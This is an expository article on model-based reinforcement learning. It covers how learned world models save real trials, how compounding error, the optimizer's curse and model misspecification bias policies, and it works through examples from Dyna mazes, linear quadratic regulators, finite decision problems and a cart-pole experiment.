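# Model-based reinforcement learning: how a learned world model saves samples and how its errors bias the policy

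## What a learned model saves and how its errors reach the policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot, a video game player or a chemical plant controller learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Real trials are slow and can cause damage, so a method that needs millions of them is rarely used outside simulation. Model-based reinforcement learning is one way to reduce the number of real trials. The agent uses its experience to fit a world model, which predicts what follows an action, and then does much of its practice inside that model. When the model's predictions are wrong, the agent practises on those errors too.

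*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the world and try out actions on them before acting. The paper also notes that researchers have no agreed definition today and use the term for systems as different as video generators and game-playing agents. In reinforcement learning, the term has a narrower core meaning. A world model (some papers write "dynamics model" or "transition model") predicts the next situation, and usually the reward, from the current situation and an action.

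### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A transition is the record of one step, (s, a, r, s′).

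A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. Running a policy for a number of steps produces a rollout, and the rewards along the rollout add up to the return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy in a state is its average return from that state, and the agent's task is to find a policy with the highest value.

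If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. This bound is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. It is also the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37 percent of its value when γ is 0.99, but almost none when γ is 0.9.

A model-free method improves its policy or value estimates directly from real transitions, without trying to predict the next state. A model-based method learns P and the reward function, or an approximation to them, and uses them to plan or to train the policy. In a small environment, the agent can estimate the probability of reaching s′ from s by action a by counting how often that happened and dividing by the number of times it tried a in s. In a large one, it trains a neural network to predict s′ from s and a, which is ordinary supervised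 learning. Designers often write the reward function themselves, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, in which case the agent only has to learn the transitions.

The yardstick for comparing the two families is sample efficiency: how little real interaction a method needs to reach a given performance.

### Dyna and the maze

The simplest demonstration of the saving is in Sutton's 1990 paper *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, which describes Dyna, a family of algorithms that alternate between the world and a learned model of it. Sutton tested Dyna on a maze, a 6-by-9 grid with some cells blocked. The agent can move up, down, left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for entering the goal cell and 0 for every other move, and after reaching the goal it returns to the start.

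The version called Dyna-Q keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a), each an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. It repeats this loop:

1. The agent takes an action in the real maze and observes the reward and the next cell.
2. It corrects the estimate for that action: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next cell, and α sets the size of the correction.
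3. It writes the outcome into a second table, which is the world model.
4. It then picks, n times over, a cell and an action that it has tried before, looks up the recorded outcome, and makes the same correction as in step 2, as if the move had just happened.

With n = 0 the agent does no planning and is an ordinary model-free learner. In a run of Dyna-Q on a maze of this kind, with 47 open cells and γ = 0.95, this agent took about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance. With 5 planning steps per real step it took about five episodes, and with 50 it took about three. Sutton's original results, averaged over 100 runs of a related algorithm, were similar. With 100 planning steps per real step, the agent generally followed the shortest path by its fourth trip.

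The second trip explains the gap. After the first trip, both agents have learned only the right move in the last cell before the goal. The model-free agent extends this back by one cell with each further trip. While the planning agent is still wandering near the start on its second trip, the corrections in step 4 carry the goal's value backwards through its table of recorded moves. By the end of that trip, its policy reaches almost back to the start.

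This comparison makes planning look better than it should, for two reasons. The model-free method passes credit back one move at a time, and one that passes it back several moves at once would have been a stronger baseline. Also, the first episode took every agent about 1,700 steps because none had learned anything yet, so the saving in real steps is probably smaller than the saving in episodes.

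### Why the saving arises

A model-free learner can waste a lot of experience. In the maze, the 1,700 steps of the first trip contained exactly one reward, so they produced only one useful correction to the Q table. The world model could learn from nearly every new move. The maze has only 188 combinations of cell and action, and once the agent has tried them all, the model is complete. The difference is larger for a robot, where a single transition may give the model dozens of joint angles and speeds to predict but give the model-free learner only one number, the reward.

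A learned model also lets the agent reuse old data. Luo and colleagues explain that typical reinforcement learning algorithms need data from the latest policy, so the agent has to collect more each time the policy improves. But what happens when a robot pushes a cup does not depend on which policy chose the push, so a model fitted to last month's pushes can help evaluate a policy created since then. This advantage is a matter of degree, because many model-free methods also store old transitions and learn from them again. However, their value estimates are tied to particular policies, while a model can be used to evaluate any policy.

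One learned model can serve many tasks. If the goal moves to another corner of the maze, the Q table still sends the agent to the old corner, but the model's record of where each move leads remains correct. The agent can change the few entries that concern the reward and plan again without taking any real steps.

Planning saves real moves but takes more computation. With 50 planning steps, the agent makes 51 corrections for every real move. This is worthwhile when real moves wear down a motor, but not when the real environment is itself a fast computer game. More importantly, the maze is an easy case because its moves have no randomness, so one visit is enough to make a table entry exactly right. In harder problems, the entries may be only roughly right, and their errors can affect the policy.

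### Planning, practice and gradients

Agents use world models in several ways, and an error does different damage in each.

In planning at decision time, the agent simulates many candidate action sequences, picks the one with the highest predicted return, carries out only its first action, and then plans again from the state it actually reaches. Engineers call this model predictive control. Because each plan starts from a real observation, prediction errors can accumulate only over the length of one plan. The drawback is that the agent must repeat this computation at every step.

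Dyna belongs to another group, in which the model generates training data. The agent simulates transitions or whole rollouts and feeds them to a learning algorithm that would also work on real ones. The trained policy is fast to run because it no longer needs the model. But errors in the simulated data become part of the policy, and new observations don't correct them until the agent collects new data and trains again.

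If the model is a neural network, the agent can also differentiate through it. The agent computes how a small change in each policy parameter would affect the predicted return, then adjusts the parameters to increase that return. This uses the model's information most fully, because it gives a direction for improving the policy as well as the score that a simulated rollout provides. However, the policy then learns from the model's derivatives, so these must be accurate too. A model's predictions can be close to every true value while their derivatives are wrong almost everywhere.

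### Where the errors come from

The most familiar cause of model error is a shortage of data. If an action succeeds half the time, the estimated probability will typically be off by 0.05 after 100 tries and by 0.005 after 10,000. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, so each extra digit of accuracy requires 100 times as much experience. Uncertainty that more data would reduce is called epistemic uncertainty. A common way to gauge it is to train an ensemble of several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions disagree.

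More data do not help when the model class cannot represent the true dynamics. For example, a ball on the ridge of a roof might roll left half the time and right half the time. A network that outputs a single next state and is trained to minimise squared error will predict the average of the two outcomes, a ball that stays on the ridge, which never happens. Luo and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a network that outputs a probability distribution over next states, most often a bell curve. This only partly helps with the ball, because a single bell curve with the right average still peaks at the ridge.

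The cause of model error that matters most for the policy is that the policy changes after the data are collected. Training makes the model accurate on the states visited by the policy that collected the data, which may be an early, clumsy version of the agent's own. As the agent improves its policy, it reaches other states, where the model may be inaccurate. For example, suppose we fit a model of a car to drives that never exceeded 80 km/h. Its errors on held-out drives will be small, since those drives were slow as well, but a planner that minimises travel time will use the model to predict how the car handles bends at 150 km/h.

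The environment may also change after the agent has learned it. Two of Sutton's experiments show that an agent corrects a model that is too optimistic more readily than one that is too pessimistic, an asymmetry that recurs in nearly every later case. In the first, he blocked the short path through a maze after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. The model was too optimistic because it still contained the blocked path. The Dyna-Q agents tried that path, hit the barrier, corrected their tables and reliably found the detour after about 800 steps. In the second, he left the old path open and added a shortcut after 3,000 steps, which made the model too pessimistic. Plain Dyna-Q never found the shortcut because its planned route never went near it. Only an agent with an exploration bonus found it. The bonus, added to each predicted reward, grew with the square root of the time since the agent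 last tried that move. It slightly reduced the agent's reward during the first 3,000 steps, when there was no shortcut to find.

So an optimistic error attracts the policy, and if the agent is still acting in the real environment, it soon discovers the mistake and loses reward only once. A pessimistic error can last forever, and the agent then misses an opportunity. Correcting optimistic errors depends entirely on acting in the real environment, so they persist when the agent trains in the model for a long time before acting, or when it has only a fixed dataset and cannot act at all.

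### Compounding error

A world model usually predicts one step ahead. To look further, the agent feeds the predicted state back in as the next input, and repeats. Prediction error grows along this chain, a problem called compounding error.

How fast a model's prediction error grows depends on the system. Suppose a model misplaces a robot by one centimetre at each step, always in the same direction. If the system neither damps nor amplifies deviations, the errors add up to 50 centimetres after 50 steps. If it damps every deviation by 10 percent per step, the total never exceeds 10 centimetres. If it amplifies every deviation by 10 percent per step, as a pole does once it starts to topple, the total exceeds 11 metres after 50 steps. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) studied neural one-step models on simulated and real systems and found that, of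 the factors it examined, instability of the underlying system correlated most strongly with large errors. Long predictions often diverged so far that they could not be used even to rank candidate actions.

The toy example assumes that each step adds an error of one centimetre, however far the simulation has drifted. In practice, the drifted states are unlike anything in the training data. They might include a robot arm that slightly overlaps the table, and the model's next error from such a state may be much larger than the last.

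In a random environment, the natural measure of a model's error is how much of the next state's probability it misplaces. If a model misplaces 1 percent at each step, the predicted and true distributions of states are guaranteed to overlap by at least 99 percent after one step, but by only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, after 100 steps. Lobel and Parr (2024) prove this bound in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

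One way to limit compounding errors is to train a model that predicts many steps at once from the current state and a whole sequence of actions, so that it never takes its own output as input within that prediction. But this relation is more complicated to learn, and Luo and colleagues warn that the model's errors may be larger as a result. The more common approach is to keep simulated rollouts short.

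### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

The errors described so far have no preferred direction, so the model overestimates some plans and underestimates others. These errors would average out if the agent chose its plan at random, but it chooses the plan with the highest prediction and so tends to pick one that the model overestimates.

Suppose an agent is choosing among 10 plans that are all worth exactly 0, and its model's prediction for each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No single prediction is biased, but the highest of the 10 is 1.54 on average, so an agent that picks that plan expects 1.54 and gets 0. The average overestimate is 0.85 with 3 plans and about 2.5 with 100. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, worked out the smaller cases for business decisions, where a firm ranks projects by estimated value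 and is regularly disappointed by the top one.

The effect does not depend on the bell curve or on equal true values. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a two-line proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The agent chooses the plan with the highest prediction, so the chosen plan's prediction is at least as high as that of the truly best plan, while its true value is no higher. Prediction minus truth is therefore at least as large for the chosen plan as for the best plan. Since the predictions are unbiased, this difference averages zero for the best plan, so it averages zero or more for the chosen plan.

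An agent whose plans are all worth 0 loses nothing by choosing the one with the highest predicted value, even if the result is disappointing. Errors do harm when they are larger for some plans than for others. Suppose we add to the 100 worthless plans one good plan, worth 1, that stays in familiar states, so the model predicts its value exactly. The highest predicted value among the worthless plans is about 2.5, and at least one of them will almost certainly be ranked above the good plan. The agent will then choose a plan it knows almost nothing about over the one it understands, because large errors produce the highest predictions.

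This is the mechanism behind model exploitation, in which a policy gains predicted return from the model's mistakes but fails to get that return in reality. Model bias is the broader term for any systematic error in a policy or its predicted return that comes from treating a wrong model as correct. Reward hacking is a related problem in which the flaw is in the stated reward instead of the predicted transitions, so the agent scores well on that reward while doing badly on the goal it was meant to express.

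Some features of real problems weaken the effect. If the plans' true values are far apart, errors seldom change which plan ranks first. Plans may also share errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equal options whose estimates are each too high or too low with equal chance. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time. If both options always share the same error, the figure is 50 percent, and the overestimate vanishes on average. Plans that pass through the same states of a world model share errors, so the effective number of independent plans is far smaller than the number the agent considers. But training a modern policy can strengthen the effect, because the policy has thousands or millions of adjustable parameters, and gradient-based training searches among them far more thoroughly than sampling 100 plans at random would.

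The textbook cure is to combine each prediction with a prior estimate of what plans of this kind are worth, giving less weight to predictions with larger likely errors, and then rank the plans by the result. Smith and Winkler showed that this removes the overrating if the assumed probabilities are right. Ben-Haim questions where those probabilities would come from. Reinforcement learning mostly uses a cruder version called pessimism, which lowers the predicted return wherever the model is uncertain. Pessimism needs only a usable measure of uncertainty, such as how much the predictions of an ensemble of models differ, but that measure misses errors that all the models share.

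### The simulation lemma

The classical result on how much damage model errors can do is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They stated it as a requirement on the model. To predict the return of every policy to within ε, the agent needs a model whose transition probabilities and rewards are accurate to within a tolerance that depends on ε, the number of states and the horizon. Later authors restated the lemma as a bound on the error in predicted return, given the model's error.

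Let the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the model has them right. Let δ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the predicted and the true distribution of the next state. Total variation is the share of the probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Then, for any policy and any starting state, the value in the model and the value in reality differ by at most

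γδ/(1−γ)².

To prove the formula, let D be the largest difference in value. In one step, the model misplaces at most a share δ of the probability. Each unit of misplaced probability can change the expected future return by at most 1/(1−γ), the largest return possible, so the first step contributes at most γδ/(1−γ) to D. The same problem then starts again one step later and contributes at most γD. Therefore D ≤ γδ/(1−γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the formula.

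If δ = 0.001, the model goes wrong about once in a thousand steps. At γ = 0.9 the limit is 0.09, which is under 1 percent of the highest possible return of 10. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 9.9, or about 10 percent of the highest possible return of 100. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but a horizon ten times longer raises the possible error about a hundredfold in absolute terms. This happens because over 100 steps the model has about a 10 percent chance of going wrong at least once, and one mistake can lose all the reward still to come.

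These limits apply to one fixed policy. If an agent picks the policy that scores best in the model, its true return can fall short of the best possible by twice the limit, because the model may underestimate the best policy's return by the full limit and overestimate the chosen policy's by the same amount. At γ = 0.99, the shortfall can reach 19.8 out of 100.

The lemma gives a worst-case bound, reached only if every model error occurs where it does the most damage and no errors cancel. Over long horizons, the bound can exceed the highest possible return, a problem that Lobel and Parr's tight version fixes. The lemma also limits the damage without establishing when a policy that exploits the errors exists, which a separate theorem covers.

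A more practical weakness is that the error must stay below δ for every state and action, including those the agent has never tried. Estimating the probability of a fifty-fifty outcome by counting takes about 250,000 tries to bring the typical error down to 0.001, and the lemma requires that accuracy everywhere. No training procedure for a neural network guarantees this. The agent can measure only the average error on its own data.

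Luo and colleagues therefore give a second version of the limit, which starts from that average. It has two parts, and both again grow with the square of the effective horizon. The first part depends on the model's average error on the data. The second depends on how much the new policy's choice of actions differs from that of the policy that collected the data, and it remains however small the first part becomes. Luo and colleagues measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. At γ = 0.9, even a divergence of 0.0001 allows an error of 2.8 on a scale of 10.

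*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves the lemma again and concludes that better guarantees will have to come from how the model is trained, because sharper analysis of the same gap would add little. The second version of the lemma suggests where to look for improvement, since its guarantee covers policies that stay close to the data, but an agent gains from planning only if its policy changes.

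## Savings that can be proved: linear systems and small decision problems

Researchers can calculate in advance how many trials a learned model will save in linear systems with quadratic costs and in problems with a finite number of states, but not in harder problems such as making a robot walk. In linear systems, learning a model takes much less data than the standard model-free methods. In finite problems, it takes less data than ordinary Q-learning but about as much as an improved version of Q-learning.

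### The linear quadratic regulator

The linear quadratic regulator is a standard test problem in control theory. The state x is a list of n numbers, such as the positions and speeds of a drone's parts, and the action u is a list of d numbers, such as motor voltages. The next state is

x′ = Ax + Bu + w,

where A and B are fixed matrices and w is random noise. At each step, the agent pays a cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu instead of earning a reward. The cost grows with the square of the distance from the target state, 0, and with the square of the effort. The matrices Q and R set how much each part counts.

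The best policy for this problem always has the linear form u = Kx for some matrix K. An agent that knows A and B can compute K by solving a standard matrix equation. A model-based agent can therefore try random actions, fit A and B by least squares, and solve the equation as if its estimates were exact. Engineers call this certainty equivalence.

Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, began by comparing two ways to evaluate a given policy from one run of T steps. The model-based method estimates how the state moves under the policy and computes the future cost from that. The model-free method, least-squares temporal difference learning, fits the value function directly, using the fact that the value of a state equals the cost of the current step plus the average value of the next state. On a family of test systems with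 n state variables, the model-based method's squared error shrinks as n²/T, while the model-free method's shrinks no faster than n³/T. With 10 state variables, the model-free method therefore needs roughly 10 times as many steps to reach the same error. Tu and Recht also proved that no method can beat n²/T on this family by more than a constant factor.

Counting equations makes the gap plausible. The matrix that maps each state to the next has n² unknown entries, and each transition supplies n equations, one for each coordinate of the next state. The value function has n(n+1)/2 unknown coefficients, but each transition supplies only one equation. If n is 10, estimating the model takes at least 10 transitions and estimating the value function takes at least 55.

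To study policy improvement, Tu and Recht chose systems in which actions cost nothing and can completely cancel the predictable part of the next state. This guarantees that policy gradient, the model-free method, converges to the best policy. Policy gradient adds random noise to each action, then shifts K towards the noise that was followed by low costs. It usually first subtracts a baseline from those costs, such as the expected cost from the current state, so that an action gets credit only for doing better than expected. The table shows how far each method's cost exceeds the optimum after N rollouts of T steps, omitting constants. The last column compares the number of rollouts needed when n = 10, d = 5 and T = 50.

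| Method | Excess cost | Relative number of rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | nd/N | 1 |
| Policy gradient, advantage baseline | d²n/N | 5 |
| Policy gradient, value baseline | Tdn²/N | 500 |
| Policy gradient, effectively no baseline | T²dn³/N | 250,000 |

The factors of T come from noise in the gradient. Without a useful baseline, policy gradient credits each action with all the costs until the end of the rollout, most of which have nothing to do with that action. The value baseline removes the part of the cost predictable from the state. The advantage baseline also removes the randomness from later steps, leaving only the action's expected effect. The model-based method avoids this noise because it relates each action only to the next state.

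The comparison favors policy gradient in one respect, because Tu and Recht gave it the true value and advantage functions, which a real agent would have to estimate. But the results cover only the limit of many rollouts, on an easy family of systems, for one policy gradient algorithm with one choice of step sizes.

Other model-free algorithms have since improved. *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression* (Song, Gros and Iannelli, 2025) reports that early analyses required about 1/ε⁴ samples to get within ε of the optimal cost. The paper's method needs about 1/ε, partly because it reuses one dataset for every policy update.

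A model-based agent in a noisy linear system also needs about 1/ε samples. Its model error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data. When that error is small, the excess cost grows only with its square, a known result that Lee, Rantzer and Matni (2024) use in *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification*. In the simulation lemma, by contrast, the loss can grow in direct proportion to the model error. The two approaches therefore scale alike with accuracy, and any remaining advantage of the model lies in factors such as n and d.

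Without noise, the model-based agent still has a large advantage. Li and Xie (2026) prove in *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator* that a simple policy gradient method needs about 1/ε transitions in that case. They also note that a fixed number of well-chosen transitions determines a noise-free linear system exactly. A model-based agent then needs no more data, however small ε is.

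### Problems with finitely many states

Now suppose the environment has S states and A actions, where A is a number and no longer a matrix. Theorists often set exploration aside by giving the agent a sampler, which returns a random next state for any state and action the agent chooses. The agent draws the same number of samples for every state and action, estimates the transition probabilities by counting, and plans as if those estimates were exact. To find a policy whose value is within ε of the best from every state, it needs about

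SA / ((1−γ)³ε²)

samples in total, leaving out constants and logarithms. Halving ε multiplies the count by 4. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99, which makes the effective horizon 10 times longer, multiplies it by 1,000.

The cube can be derived from the effective horizon H = 1/(1−γ) and the number m of samples per state and action. At each step, the agent's estimate of the average value of the next state is off by about σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of that value. The variances along a rollout add up to the variance of the return, which is at most about H². Spread over H steps, that leaves a variance of about H per step, so σ is about √H. Over H steps, the errors then add up to H√H/√m, and setting this equal to ε gives m = H³/ε². If we used only the fact that values range from 0 to H, σ could be of order H at every step, and the same calculation would give about H⁴/ε².

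Azar and colleagues showed in 2013 that planning in an estimated model achieves this count, but only with enough data to estimate the whole transition table. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, proved the same result for much smaller datasets. "Minimax optimal" means that no method can do substantially better on the hardest problems of a given size. The difficulty in the proof is the optimizer's curse, which arises because the agent chooses its policy using the same samples it uses to estimate the policy's value. Agarwal and colleagues deal with this by analysing, for each state, an altered model that doesn't use the samples from that state.

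Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result down to about SA/(1−γ) samples, below which no method can reliably beat guessing. They had to add small random changes to the rewards or use a more cautious planner. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, showed that the method works without either modification, and determined the number of samples needed, up to a constant factor, for agents that fix their sampling plan in advance. They also found gaps in Azar and colleagues' proof that no method can do better, and supplied a new proof for such agents.

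These results show that a very inaccurate model can still produce a good policy. Take a problem with a million states, 10 actions and γ = 0.9, and let ε be 1, a tenth of the largest possible return. The formula gives 1,000 samples per state and action. If an action leads to each of the million states with equal probability, 1,000 samples miss at least 99.9 percent of them, so the model misplaces at least 99.9 percent of the probability. The simulation lemma gives no useful guarantee for such a model, but planning still works because it uses the model only to average the values of the next states, and 1,000 samples are enough to estimate an average, as in an opinion poll.

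In this example, the constant and logarithm in Zurek and Chen's guarantee raise the number of samples required about 30,000-fold at 95 percent confidence. But the number required per state and action barely grows as states are added, so in a large enough problem the guarantee still holds for a model that misses nearly every possible next state.

Ordinary Q-learning, the model-free method from the maze example, needs more samples. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, proved that it needs about SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples to estimate the Q table to within ε. The extra factor of 1/(1−γ) is 100 at γ = 0.99. They also constructed a problem with only 4 states and 2 actions in which the number of samples Q-learning needs does grow with the fourth power of 1/(1−γ). The cause is again the optimizer's curse. Each correction takes the maximum over several noisy estimates, and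 later corrections spread the resulting overestimate to other states. With only one action, there is no maximum to take, and the exponent drops from 4 to 3.

A modified version removes this disadvantage. Wainwright (2019), in *Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal*, proved that it matches the model-based count up to a logarithmic factor. The algorithm works in rounds:

1. The agent saves a copy of its current Q table.
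2. It draws a large batch of samples and computes an accurate average correction for the saved table.
3. It then draws fresh samples one set at a time, and uses each set only to estimate how the correction for the current table differs from the correction for the saved one.
4. After a fixed number of such steps, it saves the new table and starts again.

The two tables are similar, so the random error in any one sample affects both corrections almost equally and mostly cancels. The agent never builds a table of transition probabilities.

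Wainwright's result, like the one for ordinary Q-learning, concerns the accuracy of the Q table, and acting on a slightly wrong Q table can lose more reward than the table's error suggests. But Agarwal and colleagues credit Sidford and colleagues with a 2018 model-free method that also finds a good policy with the optimal number of samples, before anyone had proved the same for planning in a learned model with so little data. *Variance-Reduced Cascade Q-learning* (Boveiri and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2024) presents another optimal model-free algorithm. So in finite problems with a sampler, a learned model has no inherent advantage in sample efficiency for a single task.

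### An exponential gap

The gap between model-based and model-free learning can be far larger in problems with too many states to list. In *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) constructed a family of problems in which a model-based learner needs a number of rollouts polynomial in the horizon H, while every model-free learner, as they define the term, needs about 2ᴴ.

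Their construction works like a combination lock. With 20 switches, for example, the agent sets each one up or down in turn and then pulls a handle. Each wrong switch then lights its own red lamp, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if no lamp lights. A model-based learner that knows each lamp depends only on its own switch can work out the whole code from the lamps after one attempt and open the lock on the second.

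Sun and colleagues define a model-free learner as one that receives information about a state only through the values that candidate functions assign to it. Here the candidates are the optimal Q functions for each of the roughly one million possible codes. All of them assign 0 to any final state with a red lamp, whether one lamp is lit or all 20. Each failed attempt therefore rules out only the code tried, so the learner needs about half a million attempts on average.

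The proof compares this lock with another in which a single mistake lights every lamp. A learner that is model-free in this sense cannot distinguish the two locks. Even a model-based learner must try codes one by one on the second lock, so the model-free learner must do so on both.

The model-based learner's advantage therefore depends on strong prior knowledge. Its model class must contain the true system and be simple enough to learn from few rollouts. In this example, the learner must know in advance which switch controls which lamp. Model-free theory usually makes the weaker assumption that only one of the candidate Q functions needs to be correct.

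The gap also depends on how "model-free" is defined. Sun and colleagues show that it disappears if the candidates include Q functions for other rewards, such as a reward for keeping lamp 7 off, because their values reveal the state of each lamp. In a finite problem with a full Q table, the learner loses no information under this definition. The proof therefore does not directly cover a neural network that reads all the lamps, but a network that learns only from the reward would still get the same 0 after every wrong code.

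### When the model class is wrong

All these results assume that the true system is in the model class. Tu and Recht mention a common rule of thumb that model-free methods need more data but eventually perform better, because they have no model bias. A small calculation shows how this can happen.

Suppose an agent wants to warm a room by 1.3 degrees and minimise the expected squared error. A heater setting u raises the temperature by u + 0.3u² degrees on average, so the best setting is 1. Draughts add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The agent tries settings 0, 1 and 2 equally often and fits a straight line to the results. The true average rises are 0, 1.3 and 3.2 degrees, and with unlimited data the best-fitting line is 1.6u − 0.1. This line predicts a rise of 1.5 degrees at setting 1, so the agent instead chooses 0.875, where the predicted rise is 1.3 degrees. The room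 actually warms by about 1.1 degrees. The agent rejects the best setting, even though it tried it in a third of its trials, because a straight line cannot pass through all three averages.

The table compares this agent with one whose model includes the squared term, and with a model-free policy gradient agent. The policy gradient agent varies its setting randomly by about 0.1, receives only the squared error, and uses ideal step sizes. The numbers are approximate expected costs above the unavoidable cost of the draughts, calculated from large-sample formulas.

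| Trials | Straight-line model | Model with squared term | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.030 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 0.038 | 0.0003 | 0.0023 |

More data removes the variance, but the straight-line model keeps its bias of 0.038, and policy gradient does better after about 570 trials. Policy gradient never does as well as the correct model, which needs between seven and eight times fewer trials, so the problem is the choice of model class and not the use of a model. With fewer than about 50 trials, the straight-line model does better than even the correct model because it has fewer coefficients to estimate.

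The size of the bias also depends on where the data come from. If the agent collects new data at settings 0.9, 1 and 1.1 and fits another straight line, the lasting excess cost falls from 0.038 to about 0.000004, because a line fits the heater well near the best setting, though poorly over the whole range. An agent that can keep collecting data close to its current policy may therefore do well with a model that is wrong elsewhere.

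Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in the linear quadratic regulator. Their agent builds its model from a small set of basis matrices. It can learn these in advance from related systems, but they do not fit the new system exactly. In their bound on the total extra cost over T steps, estimating the coefficients adds a term that grows with √T, and the misfit adds one that grows with T. If the misfit is small, its term dominates only in long runs, so in short runs the imperfect basis can be better than learning the system from scratch. More data cannot remove the misfit term unless the agent also corrects the basis.

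Control engineers face a similar choice between indirect control, which fits a model first, and direct control, which computes actions straight from recorded data. *On Direct vs Indirect Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2021) found that models with too few dimensions gave less variable results on small datasets but kept a larger bias. The direct method's shortfall vanished as the dataset grew. *Bridging direct & indirect data-driven control formulations via regularizations and relaxations* (2021) recommends fitting a model when noise is the main problem, and using direct control when the system is nonlinear or the model has the wrong number of dimensions.

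If no model in the class is correct, the agent can still choose which errors to accept. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* gives the example of a scene with a television flickering in the background. A model too simple to represent the flicker may reduce its average prediction error by distorting the objects that matter. Training the model to match only what affects the policy's value avoids this, but requires knowing which policies and rewards will matter.

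Another option is to use the model only as a starting point. Qu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Model-Based and Model-Free Methods for Nonlinear Control*, studied systems with a linear part and a nonlinear part. They computed a controller from the linear part alone, then improved it by policy gradient on the full system. The improved controller outperformed the original, and they proved that it comes close to the best possible controller if the nonlinear part meets certain conditions.

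## Balancing a pole with seconds of data

Researchers use standard tasks to measure how many trials a real machine needs, because no formula gives the number. A common task is the cart-pole, a pole hinged to a cart on a track. The agent can only push the cart left or right. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. An upright pole is unstable, so small prediction errors grow quickly.

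### Two planners with the same data

Schneider (1996) wrote *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* with factories in mind. Operators run a production line conservatively, so its records cover only a narrow range of conditions. Managers want the line to respond faster but can't risk a breakdown while a controller learns. Schneider tested his method on a simulated cart-pole that had to travel 17 units to a target as fast as possible without dropping the pole. The penalty at each step was the squared distance from the target state plus a small term for force, and dropping the pole added 1,000,000.

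Schneider first pushed the cart at random near the balanced position, collected 20 data points, fitted a linear model and computed a linear quadratic regulator from it. This controller could bring the cart to the target from 10 units away, but it dropped the pole when the cart started further out. He then used the controller, with random noise added, to collect 50 data points from a start only 1 unit away. He fitted a nonlinear model to these points by Bayesian locally weighted regression. For each prediction, this method fits a small linear model that gives nearby data points the most weight. The prediction is a probability distribution, narrow where data are dense and wide where they are sparse.

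Schneider compared two planners that used this model. Both divide the states into a grid of 9,801 points and compute V(x), the lowest total cost from state x to the end of the task. The deterministic planner treats the model's central prediction f(x, u) as certain:

V(x) = min over u of [L(x, u) + V(f(x, u))],

where u is the force and L is the cost of one step. The averaging planner replaces the last term with the average of V over all possible next states, weighted by the probabilities that the model assigns to them.

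| Controller | Data points | Cost from 17 units away |
|---|---|---|
| Linear quadratic regulator | 20 | failure |
| Deterministic planner | 50 | failure |
| Averaging planner, first run | 50 | 12,393 |
| Averaging planner, second run | 221 | 7,114 |
| Averaging planner, third run | 272 | 6,270 |

The deterministic planner succeeded from 12 units away, hardly further than the linear controller, and crashed from greater distances. Its best path took the pole through angles and speeds far from any in the data, where the model's predictions were little better than guesses. The averaging planner used the same model, but in those regions the wide distributions put some probability on a dropped pole. A 1 percent chance of a drop adds 10,000 to the expected cost, nearly as much as the total cost of the first run. The planner therefore kept the pole within 0.13 radians (about 7 degrees) of upright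 and let the cart overshoot the target instead of braking hard. Each run added data, which narrowed the distributions and allowed a faster policy on the next run. The averaging planner never dropped the pole in the three runs, and further runs brought no significant improvement.

This was a small experiment on one simulated system. The caution also came from the large penalty, because averaging over uncertainty discourages a risky action only when a bad surprise would raise the cost more than a good one would lower it. With a different cost function, the same averaging can encourage risk.

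### How model bias got its name

Atkeson (1997) wrote in *Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that planners "amplify modeling error". He attributed this to the effect Smith and Winkler later called the optimizer's curse, and to some planners' use of the model's derivatives, which are noisier than its predictions.

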